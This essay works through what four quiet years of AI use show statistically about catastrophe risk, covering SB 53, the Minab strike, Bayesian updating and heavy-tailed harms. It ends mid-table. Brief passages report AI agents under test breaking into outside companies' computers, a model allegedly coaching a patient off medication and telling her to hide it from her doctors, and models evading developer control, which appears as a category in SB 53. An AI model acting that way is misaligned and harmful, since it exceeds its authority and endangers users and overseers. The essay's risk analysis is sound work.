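# What a run of years without AI catastrophe can and cannot tell us

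## What counts as an AI catastrophe, and what does the record show so far?

An AI catastrophe is a single event in which an AI system helps to cause deaths or damage above a stated threshold. Lawmakers have begun to write such thresholds into statutes, and forecasters have published probabilities that such an event will happen within a given number of years. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought general-purpose AI to a mass public. In the four years of very wide use since then, there has been no event that everyone recognises as a disaster. People who disagreed about the danger at the start also disagree about how much those years should change anyone's mind.

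Suppose that in November 2022 Ana put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% a year, and Ben put it at 0.1%. Four years pass without one. Ben thinks Ana should now lower her estimate to near his. Ana replies that even at 10% a year, four years without a catastrophe were more likely than not, so she has little to explain. We need a few terms from statistics to work out how far each of them should revise their estimate.

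The *rate* is the expected number of events per unit of exposure. Ana's rate is about one catastrophe every ten years, and Ben's is about one every thousand years. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for an event to occur. It can be counted in calendar years, but road safety researchers count miles driven, and for AI one could count queries or systems in use. The fourth year after ChatGPT's release has far more exposure than the first by either count. A *quiet period* is a stretch of time with no event above the chosen threshold.

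A *prior* is the probability that a person gives to a hypothesis before taking account of some evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. How much the two differ depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Four quiet years had a chance of about 66% if Ana is right about the rate, and 99.6% if Ben is right. The ratio is about 1.5 to 1 in Ben's favour, so an onlooker who began at even odds between them should make a small but real shift, to about 60 to 40. Had Ana said 50% a year, the ratio would have been about 16 to 1, and the onlooker would have good reason to drop her view.

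The last term is *heavy tail*. A distribution has a heavy tail when very large events are rare but still common enough to dominate the total or the average. Wealth is distributed this way, but height is not, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. If a billionaire joins a room of a thousand ordinary earners, that one person probably owns more than all the others together. If harm from AI is distributed like wealth, most of the expected harm comes from events too rare to have occurred in four years, so a run of years with only small losses is a poor guide to the average.

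### Where lawmakers and forecasters draw the line

The most concrete definition is in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property losses, including losses of intangible property. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

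Besides the toll, the definition requires that the incident involve a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere.

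The definition requires both the toll and one of the listed kinds of conduct. A model that slipped its developer's control would meet it only if the incident also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. *California's SB 53*, a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the toll and the kinds of conduct side by side, as if any one of them sufficed. On that reading, a loss of control that harmed nobody would be a catastrophe.

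The figure of 50 people is arbitrary, and a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives it as 100. Legislators have also differed over how closely the harm must be tied to the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's RAISE Act, as it then stood before the legislature, covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a stricter test than California's "materially contribute".

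Researchers who write about global risk use a far higher threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples of catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the term for risks that affect roughly 10% of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and calls a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Organizers of forecasting tournaments have tended to ask about the death of a tenth of humanity, and about extinction. Killing a tenth of humanity is a much higher threshold than affecting a tenth. The 1918 influenza, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists among its historical examples, killed 50 to 100 million people, but that was only about 3 to 6% of the people then alive.

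A tenth of humanity today is more than 800 million people, some 16 million times the Californian figure. AI has obviously not killed that many people, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low, since even people who fear such an event mostly did not expect it by 2026. An absence of events above the Californian threshold would be stronger evidence, because smaller events should happen more often, though it is also much harder to establish.

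### Events that might already qualify

The most serious candidate is the strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two US cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, the mission's chair had spoken of more than 168 dead, according to UN News (2026). On either count, the toll is about three times what SB 53 requires.

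AI's role is disputed. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest and rank targets. It also takes in document summaries from large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The compound had probably been on a target list that the military built up over decades. Reviewers missed new walls and a separate entrance in the satellite images, and an internet search would have turned up the school.

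A later Bloomberg investigation, summarised by EconoTimes, linked the software more directly to the strike. It reported that military records still labelled the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that Maven then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day, and that some US Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry.

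These accounts can be reconciled. People let a record go out of date, and a faster process carried the mistake through with less checking. Defense One (2026) drew that conclusion from the Pentagon's preliminary findings, writing that Maven lets targeting move faster than humans can validate the steps. The legal scholar Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also thinks that bad data probably led to the strike, and blames the Defense Department for running a process that was deeply flawed with or without AI.

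Under SB 53, the Minab strike does not count as a catastrophe. By every published account, humans ordered it, no model escaped anyone's control, and it involved no weapon of the kinds the law lists. The law's exclusion for lawful federal activity might not have applied, because the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Under a simpler test, whether AI materially contributed to more than 50 deaths in one event, the strike probably does count if Bloomberg's sources are right. Some doubt remains because, if people had put the site on the list years earlier, the missiles would quite possibly have hit the school even without Maven.

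With other military uses, the difficulty is deciding where one event ends and the next begins. Reason's *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026) describes testimony from Israeli intelligence officers that they used AI to surveil and kill Palestinians in Gaza, including civilians; the Israeli military denies the allegations. It also reports that Russia and Ukraine are fielding drones that choose their own targets when they lose radio contact with their pilots. These drones come closer than Minab to killing without human oversight, but a single drone seldom kills more than a few people, and its guidance software is almost certainly far smaller than a frontier model. The deaths in Gaza accumulated over many strikes, so to meet a threshold for a single event, one would have to identify a particular strike and show what the software did in it.

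Cyberattacks are the most likely way to meet the billion-dollar half of the test. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers becoming "AI agent babysitters" while models attack sites autonomously. Lawyers could dispute whether this supervision amounts to meaningful human oversight. The costs that companies report are mostly far below $1 billion. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average AI-enabled breach at $6 million, about $1 million above the average for all breaches. Surveys of this type usually include lost business and clean-up costs, which may not count as property damage under the law. There appears to be no public report of an AI-run attack causing a billion-dollar loss. This is the least certain part of the finding, because large losses take months to add up and victims have reasons to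 keep them private.

The attribution of attacks to AI is also loose. IBM calls a quarter of malicious breaches AI-enabled, while CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) gives a far higher share for ransomware. The figures cover different sets of attacks, but a gap that wide suggests that the people counting also define AI involvement differently. The term can cover anything from asking a chatbot to polish an email to handing the whole intrusion to an agent.

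In summer 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside companies' computers. Unlike Minab, these break-ins involved conduct resembling what SB 53 describes but did not cause the toll it describes.

No publicly known event up to early December 2026 clearly meets the Californian definition. There is no official count yet. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but it exempts those reports from public-records requests, and the office's anonymised, aggregated yearly summaries do not begin until January 2027.

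### Harm that arrives in small pieces

A threshold for single events leaves out harm that comes one case at a time. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that its GPT-4o model produced a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication, with instructions to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). No court has yet tested the claim. Even if it is true, and the same flaw in the same model caused fifty more such deaths in separate households, they would not obviously count as "a single incident", though a public health agency would treat similar deaths from a defective drug as one disaster.

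The same holds for money, since at IBM's average, about 170 AI-enabled breaches add up to $1 billion. The AI Incident Database, a public list of reported harms, had numbered its incidents up to at least 1,697 by September 2026. If we add up small harms, then, these years were not quiet. But the single-event threshold is the right one for Ana and Ben's disagreement, because their figures were for the chance of one very large event. Small harms bear on that chance only indirectly, as evidence of how the sizes of AI harms are distributed.

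### When the clock starts

The record covers four years if we count from the release of ChatGPT, but militaries were using AI well before that. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) cites reporting that the Pentagon brought Project Maven's image-recognition algorithms into Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Counting from then would give nine years. The number of strikes those algorithms aided is still classified, so nobody outside the military can check the record for the extra five years.

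The record looks worse if it goes back further. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis combat system had marked the plane with a fighter jet's icon, and that the crew deferred to the label although other data contradicted it. Few people today would call Aegis an AI system. But the failure resembles Minab's, in that people trusted a wrong entry in a machine, so anyone who counts Minab as an AI catastrophe needs a reason to exclude the Vincennes.

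A strict reading of SB 53 puts the start date later. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at roughly a fifth of that. By this definition, the exposure began only when a developer first crossed the threshold, probably in late 2024 or early 2025, so the period without a catastrophe has lasted about two years.

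The same definition must be used to count both the years and the events. It would be a mistake to claim decades of safety by counting every automated system since the 1980s, and then claim a clean record by counting only frontier models that acted alone. November 2022 is a reasonable compromise for the start date because forecasts of AI catastrophe are mostly about general-purpose systems in wide use, which began then. Under California's toll and conditions on conduct, there have been no publicly established events in the four years since. Relaxing the conditions on conduct gives a contested count of one.

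## How much should quiet years lower the estimate if the risk is constant?

The simplest model of a rare disaster is a Poisson process, in which the rate never changes and a quiet year makes the next one neither safer nor more dangerous. This model is plainly too simple for AI, whose systems change every few months, but it shows how much four quiet years should lower the estimate if each counts in full as evidence about the next. The example used here is California's threshold, including its conditions on conduct, which no event has met since November 2022. The arithmetic is the same for any other threshold that no event has crossed.

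### The chance of seeing nothing

Let r be the rate per year and T the number of years. Cut the period into n equal slices, with n very large. Each slice has a chance of about rT/n of containing a catastrophe, so the chance that every slice is empty is (1 − rT/n)^n. As the slices get thinner, this expression approaches exp(−rT), where exp is the exponential function. At Ana's rate of 10% a year, four quiet years have a chance of exp(−0.4), or 67%. (Multiplying 0.9 by itself four times gives the slightly lower 66% of the earlier example, because that treats 10% as a yearly probability and not as a rate.)

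The same formula shows which rates a quiet record can rule out. By convention, researchers reject a rate at 95% confidence if a record this quiet would have less than a 5% chance of occurring at that rate. Since exp(−3) is almost exactly 5%, after T quiet years they can reject any rate above 3/T. This is called the *rule of three*. After four quiet years the limit is about 0.75 a year. At that rate, any given year would have a 53% chance of at least one catastrophe, and hardly anyone in 2022 thought the risk was that high. Rejecting Ana's 10% this way would take 30 quiet years, and rejecting 1% would take 300.

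### One per cent against ten

A record too short to rule out an estimate can still be evidence against it. Four quiet years had a 67% chance under Ana's estimate of 10% a year and a 96% chance under a milder estimate of 1% a year, a likelihood ratio of about 1.43 in favour of the milder one. Someone who began at even odds should now be at 59 to 41 in favour of 1%. Their expected rate, the average of the two rates weighted by their probabilities, falls by about a seventh, from 5.5% to 4.7% a year.

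Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by only 1.09, so they would not reach 20 to 1 until about 33 years had passed. A catastrophe is ten times as likely under the 10% rate, so it would shift the odds toward that rate by a factor of ten, and undoing that shift would take about 26 more quiet years.

This is why the dispute over Minab matters to the statistics. Anyone who relaxes the conditions on conduct and counts the strike has one event in four years instead of none. If the two hypotheses are a 1% and a 10% annual risk of this broader type of event, the record then favours 10% by about 7 to 1, so counting this one strike outweighs all the evidence from the quiet years.

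### Where the estimate starts

People seldom split their belief between two exact rates. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect if every yearly probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the outset. After n years with s events, the chance of an event in the next year is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This *rule of succession* gives 1/6, or about 17%, after four quiet years. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a starting point with more weight near 0 and 1. His formula, (s + ½)/(n + 1), gives 1/10 after the same four years.

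Both rules start at 50% for the first year, before any evidence. Nobody in the argument over AI started there, so most of the fall from 50% to 17% or 10% only corrects the starting figure. Laplace's answer also depends on the unit of time. Applied to 48 quiet months instead of four quiet years, his rule gives about a 20% chance of a catastrophe in the next twelve months.

A *gamma prior* lets people start from their own estimate of the rate. Someone who uses it with settings *a* and *b* reasons as if they had already seen *a* catastrophes in *b* years, so their starting estimate is *a*/*b*. The prior gives each rate *r* a weight proportional to *r*^(*a*−1) × exp(−*br*). The chance of *T* quiet years at that rate is exp(−*rT*). Multiplying the two gives the same expression with *b* + *T* in place of *b*, so the estimate after *T* quiet years is *a*/(*b* + *T*).

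| Starting view | Estimate at the start | After four quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace: every yearly probability equally plausible | 50% | 17% |
| Jeffreys: more weight near 0 and 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Even odds between 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Gamma, a = 10, b = 100 | 10% | 9.6% |
| Gamma, a = 1, b = 10 | 10% | 7.1% |
| Gamma, a = 0.1, b = 1 | 10% | 2% |

The last three people all started at 10% a year and saw the same four quiet years, but their estimates end up almost a factor of five apart. The person with b = 100 started with the equivalent of a century of experience, so four more years barely change the estimate. The person with b = 1 started out thinking the rate was probably tiny but might be enormous, and the quiet years made the enormous rates unlikely. To know how much Ana should revise her 10%, we would have to know how firmly she held it, and forecasters rarely publish that.

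When no events have occurred, the prior dominates because the only other estimate, the observed frequency, is zero. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) write the updated estimate as a weighted average of the prior estimate and the observed frequency. The weights are proportional to b, the amount of imaginary data the prior represents, and T, the amount of real data. An observed frequency of zero therefore shrinks the prior estimate by a factor of b/(b + T). Statisticians often choose a prior for mathematical convenience and trust that plentiful data will outweigh it. Zhao and colleagues object that this doesn't work for catastrophic failures, because engineers rarely see one, and when they do they redesign the machine, which makes the old data obsolete.

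### How engineers treat failure-free operation

The same problem arises in testing self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far such cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, then n miles without a death give a confidence of C = 1 − R^n. With R set to the human rate and C to 95%, n is about 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

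A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If no one died over that distance, it would show only that the cars were probably no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. If the cars were as deadly as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to say something useful about the injury rate.

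In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, Jones (2025) calls the 400 years silly because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. The complaint about time is fair, but the cars would still have to drive the same number of miles. Jones also quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND conclusion when the only evidence is distance driven without an accident.

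By the end of June 2026, driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven about 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas, almost exactly the RAND figure. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Waymo's published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show whether the cars pass the RAND test. Even with no deaths, the mileage would fall just short of what 95% confidence requires.

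The evidence is much better for less severe crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer, which implies about three such crashes instead of about 58. For crashes with any injury, Waymo reports a reduction of 82%, or 841 fewer. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so none of these figures applies directly to the whole road network behind the RAND benchmark.

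After 271 million miles, Waymo has strong evidence about injuries and weak evidence about deaths. AI similarly has many small harms on record and no clear catastrophe, but it has no equivalent of the human driving record to compare them with.

### Choosing the worst prior that fits

Before a car drives its first mile on the road, its makers have run simulations and checked the emergency braking, so they already have some confidence in it. But Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior, with a weight for every possible rate, and people who try to supply one end up inventing most of it. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the part they can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the RAND problem.

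Their assessor has to supply three numbers. The first is an engineering goal, in their example a car 100 times as safe as a human driver. The second is the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal. The third is a floor, the lowest death rate any car could achieve given that tyres burst and engines fail. Infinitely many complete priors fit these numbers, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim at issue, here that the car is no deadlier than a human driver.

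For a record without deaths, the worst prior has only two points. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal, this prior puts 90% of the weight on a car that only just meets it and 10% on a car that is very slightly deadlier than a human driver. The second car makes the claim false while keeping a clean record as likely as possible. The assessor is then comparing two rates, as with 1% and 10%.

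An assessor with 90% prior confidence starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95%. That requires a likelihood ratio of 2.1, or 69 million miles without a death. An assessor with 10% prior confidence needs a ratio of 171, or 476 million miles. The RAND figure of 275 million lies between the two. One death raises the requirement steeply. The assessor with 90% prior confidence would then need 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of about 4 deaths per billion miles, while one who used a uniform prior would need 1.15 billion.

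The same calculation works for AI. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the rate of catastrophe is no higher than Ben's 0.1% a year, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below Ana's 10%. Four quiet years raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 93%, and reaching 95% takes about seven and a half. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence in Ben's figure gets to 14% after four years and needs about 52 years to reach 95%. Neither assessor could use the method to support a rate below 0.1%, however long the quiet lasted, because neither has claimed any knowledge about lower rates.

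A prior chosen for convenience can affect an estimate more than the assessor realises. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that acts only on demand, such as a system that shuts down a reactor. They ask how many demands it must handle without failure to justify 99% confidence that it will handle the next 46. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. When they keep only a few probabilities from that prior and assume the worst about the rest, the answer is about 47,000. The tenfold gap comes entirely from the fine detail of the uniform prior, which few assessors could defend. They also warn that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, so an assessor cannot choose one pessimistic prior and use it for every claim.

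The estimate therefore depends heavily on the initial confidence, and engineers can justify theirs better than AI developers can. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW avoided the "approval trap" of testing only the finished car. In their simplified example, three sensors watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them see one. Over 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. Laplace's rule gives them failure chances of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the combined system fails about once in 90,000 encounters. Testing only the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so knowing the design cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

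Developers of large language models cannot take their systems apart so neatly. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a structured argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They looked at a fragment with only seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone could reach that level where the components involve judgments about the future. If they are right, someone assessing AI who claims 90% prior confidence in a very low rate of catastrophe is mostly reporting an opinion, which may be correct but which four quiet years have done little to test.

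### When more trials add nothing

Every calculation so far has assumed that trials are independent, so each clean mile or quiet year counts as new evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens when an assessor has some doubt about this. Their model has two unknowns: the chance x that the software fails on any given demand, and the chance that it fails on the next demand after a failure. When the two are equal, the trials are independent. When a failure is always followed by another, the software either handles every demand or fails every one, so its chance of passing n tests is 1 − x, whatever n is.

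One example is a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which had a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. If the tests are independent, it takes between 10,000 and 100,000 of them to show with 99% confidence that the system meets the target. If the tests are perfectly correlated, they all pass or all fail together. A system that only just misses the target then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, and running a million more would not change that chance.

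A real assessor does not know which case applies. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor with a 5% suspicion that successes cluster, and compute the lowest confidence in the target that fits this view. As faultless tests accumulate, that confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because even a good system with independent trials would eventually fail, so such a system is unlikely to produce an extremely long clean run. A bad system whose successes cluster is as likely to pass a million tests as one, so it eventually becomes the best explanation for the run.

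Software simple enough to be free of faults is an exception. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the assessor gives some probability to perfection, confidence levels off instead of collapsing, because perfect software would also produce an endless clean run. The paper also shows that a few scattered failures can leave an assessor more confident than none, since isolated failures are evidence against clustering. Clean runs can cluster for mundane reasons, such as tests that are too easy or checkers who miss failures.

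The collapse is a worst case, and it depends on what the assessor wants to know. In the extreme version of the model, software that has passed once will always pass, so its record is an excellent guide to the next demand but a poor one to what happens after a change, such as a new version or a new kind of user. Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect of such a change for cars. An assessor whose confidence rests on 69 million clean miles, and who is 99% sure that an updated car is no worse than the old one, still needs about 19 million clean miles in the new version. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the figure is 170 million, more than the old car needed. AI developers replace their models several times a year, and many people who worry about catastrophe expect newer models to be more dangerous.

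### Years, queries or deployments?

The choice of unit can reverse what a record seems to show. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. A resident counting crashes per year would have concluded that the service was getting worse, even though a passenger counting them per mile would have concluded the opposite.

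The enormous number of AI queries that have done no great harm is less reassuring than some people think. When use is growing fast, past exposure is small compared with future exposure, so a clean record limits the future risk less. If, for illustration, AI use doubled every year, the four years so far would contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of exposure, and the fifth would contain 16. The rule of three would then exclude rates above 3/15, or 0.2 per unit, but a rate just under that limit would still mean about three catastrophes in the fifth year alone. If we counted exposure in calendar years instead, the same record would limit the expected number for that year to 0.75.

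Counting by use also changes the comparison between 1% and 10%, and the direction depends on which year the forecasters had in mind. If the two figures describe the risk in the fourth year, the earlier years were less risky, and the likelihood ratio drops from 1.43 to about 1.18. If they describe the first year and the risk has doubled each year along with use, the ratio rises to almost 4. The quiet years therefore count more against someone who said in 2022 that the risk was 10% a year and would grow in proportion to use than they do against Ana's view.

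Another weakness of counting queries is that they are far from independent. A billion conversations with one model all test the same weights and safeguards. If the danger is that some user will eventually find a way to misuse a model, each new user is roughly a new trial, and counting queries or users makes sense. But if the model has a hidden flaw that appears only under conditions ordinary users never create, the second half-billion conversations add almost no evidence to the first.

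For flaws of that kind, it is better to count deployments, meaning releases of new models, but there are few of them. If developers had released 30 separate frontier models without a catastrophe, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about 10% per release. At ten releases a year, that still allows an average of one catastrophe a year. Even 30 may be too high a count, since successive models from one company share much of their data and training methods, and a flaw in one could easily recur in the next.

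Calendar years are a crude unit, but Ana and Ben both stated their forecasts per year, and counting years avoids treating many near-identical conversations as independent evidence. Someone who believes that catastrophes would come from widespread misuse could reasonably count use instead, but would then have to say how the risk changes from year to year.

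## What changes when harms are heavy-tailed?

Expected harm is the rate of events multiplied by their average size, and a quiet period limits only the rate. The examples below use a threshold of 50 deaths in a single event and keep California's conditions on conduct, so the four years since November 2022 still count as quiet. By the rule of three, that record excludes rates above about 0.75 such events a year. If the average event killed 150 people, the expected toll would be at most about 110 deaths a year. If it killed 34,000, the limit would be about 25,000. The record doesn't show which average is right, because it contains no events to measure.

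Accidents can also become less frequent while the worst ones become larger. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiles 174 accidents at civil nuclear facilities since 1946. Accidents costing more than $20 million became much less frequent per reactor from the 1970s, and their median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, and the 2011 Fukushima accident alone accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the database. Some of the fall in the median may reflect better reporting of small accidents after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes a similar pattern in AI, where incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest possible loss from one incident appears to be rising.

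### Power laws and the tail exponent

The standard model of a heavy tail is a *power law*, also known as a Pareto distribution. Let u be the smallest size at which the law holds. The chance that an event of at least size u exceeds a larger size x is

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−a)

where a is the *tail exponent*. If a is 1, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare. If a is 2, it is a hundred times as rare, and if a is 0.5, only about three times as rare. The ratio is the same at every scale, so going from 50 deaths to 500 reduces the probability by the same factor as going from 5 million to 50 million.

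*Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) collects published exponents for many kinds of disaster. For deaths, they are about 1.4 for tornadoes and terrorist attacks, 0.58 for hurricanes and 0.41 for earthquakes. Earthquake energy has an exponent of about 1, so earthquake deaths have a much heavier tail than earthquake energy. Hanson suggests that large shocks may do extra harm by making societies collapse. Whatever the reason, an exponent for one measure of harm, such as dollars, may be wrong for another, such as deaths.

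The exponent a also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean. The mean is the sum, over all sizes x, of each size multiplied by its probability density, a·u^a·x^(−a−1). This sum is finite only if a is greater than 1, and it then equals u·a/(a − 1). The variance, which measures how widely sizes spread around the mean, is finite only if a is greater than 2. When a is between 1 and 2, the observed average approaches the true mean slowly, and the usual margins of error do not apply.

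Any real record has a finite average, even when the underlying distribution has an infinite mean. Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that this average varies enormously from one record to the next, so it is no guide to what another record would show. The largest of n events typically grows in proportion to n^(1/a). When a is 0.5, a record ten times as long typically has a largest event about a hundred times as large, and the average keeps rising as data accumulate.

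Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law but kept their real average of about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past these people in random order would see long runs of tiny ones and could easily conclude that giants did not exist.

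Readers need to convert published exponents before comparing them, because researchers use several conventions:

| Reported number | Relation to a | Mean is finite if | Variance is finite if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent | a | above 1 | above 2 |
| Density exponent | a + 1 | above 2 | above 3 |
| Extreme-value shape parameter, ξ | 1/a | below 1 | below 1/2 |

The Greek letter α can mean either exponent. Hanson uses it for the tail exponent, and Newman uses it for the density exponent. For the sizes of wars, Clauset reports a density exponent of 1.53, while Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, report a shape parameter of about 1.5. These similar numbers correspond to tail exponents of 0.53 and 0.67, respectively. A single paper can also mix conventions. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s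 with Cyber Kittens*, fit a density exponent of 1.74 to cyber losses, but one of their equations prints 10^(−1.74) for a value that equals 10^(−0.74), ten times as large.

### Why the observed average usually falls short

Suppose a is 1.1, just high enough for a finite mean. The mean is then 11u, or 550 deaths if the threshold u is 50. Half of all events kill fewer than 94 people, and 93% of events kill fewer than the mean. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) puts the share below the mean at over 90% for a tail exponent of 1.15, which corresponds to the popular rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth.

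If harms follow a Pareto distribution with minimum size u and tail exponent a, events larger than x account for a share (x/u)^(−(a−1)) of expected harm. When a = 1.1, only one event in a thousand exceeds 1000^(1/1.1) times u, or about 534u. Those events account for 534^(−0.1), or about 53%, of expected harm.

A record of 100 events has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of containing none of these rare events. The average size in such a record is typically about 5u, less than half the true mean of 11u. In the other 10% of records, the average is usually too high, sometimes by a huge factor, which brings the average over all possible records back to 11u. Someone with only one record will probably see an average that is too low.

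In *What You See and What You Don't See*, Taleb (2020) calculates how much of the true mean comes from events larger than any in the record. With a tail exponent of 1.1 (lower exponents mean heavier tails), his formula gives an average share of 63% for a record of 100 events and 41% for 10,000. The share drops quickly as the tail gets lighter, to 19% for 100 events with an exponent of 1.5.

Taleb also shows that after n events, the next one has about a 1/n chance of being the largest yet, however heavy the tail. After 100 observations, that chance is about 1% for both heights and fortunes. But a new tallest person is likely to be only slightly taller than the last, while a new largest event is on average 11 times as large as the old one when the tail exponent a is 1.1. From a long history, we can thus infer that a larger event is unlikely to come next, but not how much larger it would be.

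One remedy is to estimate the tail exponent *a* first, then calculate the mean from it. The usual estimate of *a* is 1 divided by the average of ln(*x*/*u*), the natural logarithm of each event's size *x* divided by the minimum size *u*. Every event contributes to this estimate, but taking logarithms keeps any single very large one from dominating it. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that a mean calculated this way has a smaller error than the observed average. Cirillo and Taleb call the result a *shadow mean*, and they estimate that for wars it is at least 1.5 times the observed average.

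This remedy works poorly when a is near 1. With 100 events and a at 1.1, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.11. An estimate one standard error too low (0.99) implies an infinite mean, while one two standard errors too high (1.32) implies a mean of only about 4u. The fitted mean is still less biased than the observed average, but it can be badly wrong.

### What the absence of giants rules out

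Small events can sometimes reduce the fear of large ones, because if a tail is very heavy, large events should turn up fairly often among the small ones. Suppose 100 events exceed a threshold u. The chance that none of them exceeds 50u is (1 − 50^(−a))^100. If u is 50 deaths, 50u is 2,500 deaths.

| Tail exponent a | Chance that none of 100 events exceeds 50u | Average deaths per event, no upper limit | Average deaths per event, limit of 8 billion |
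|---|---|---|---|
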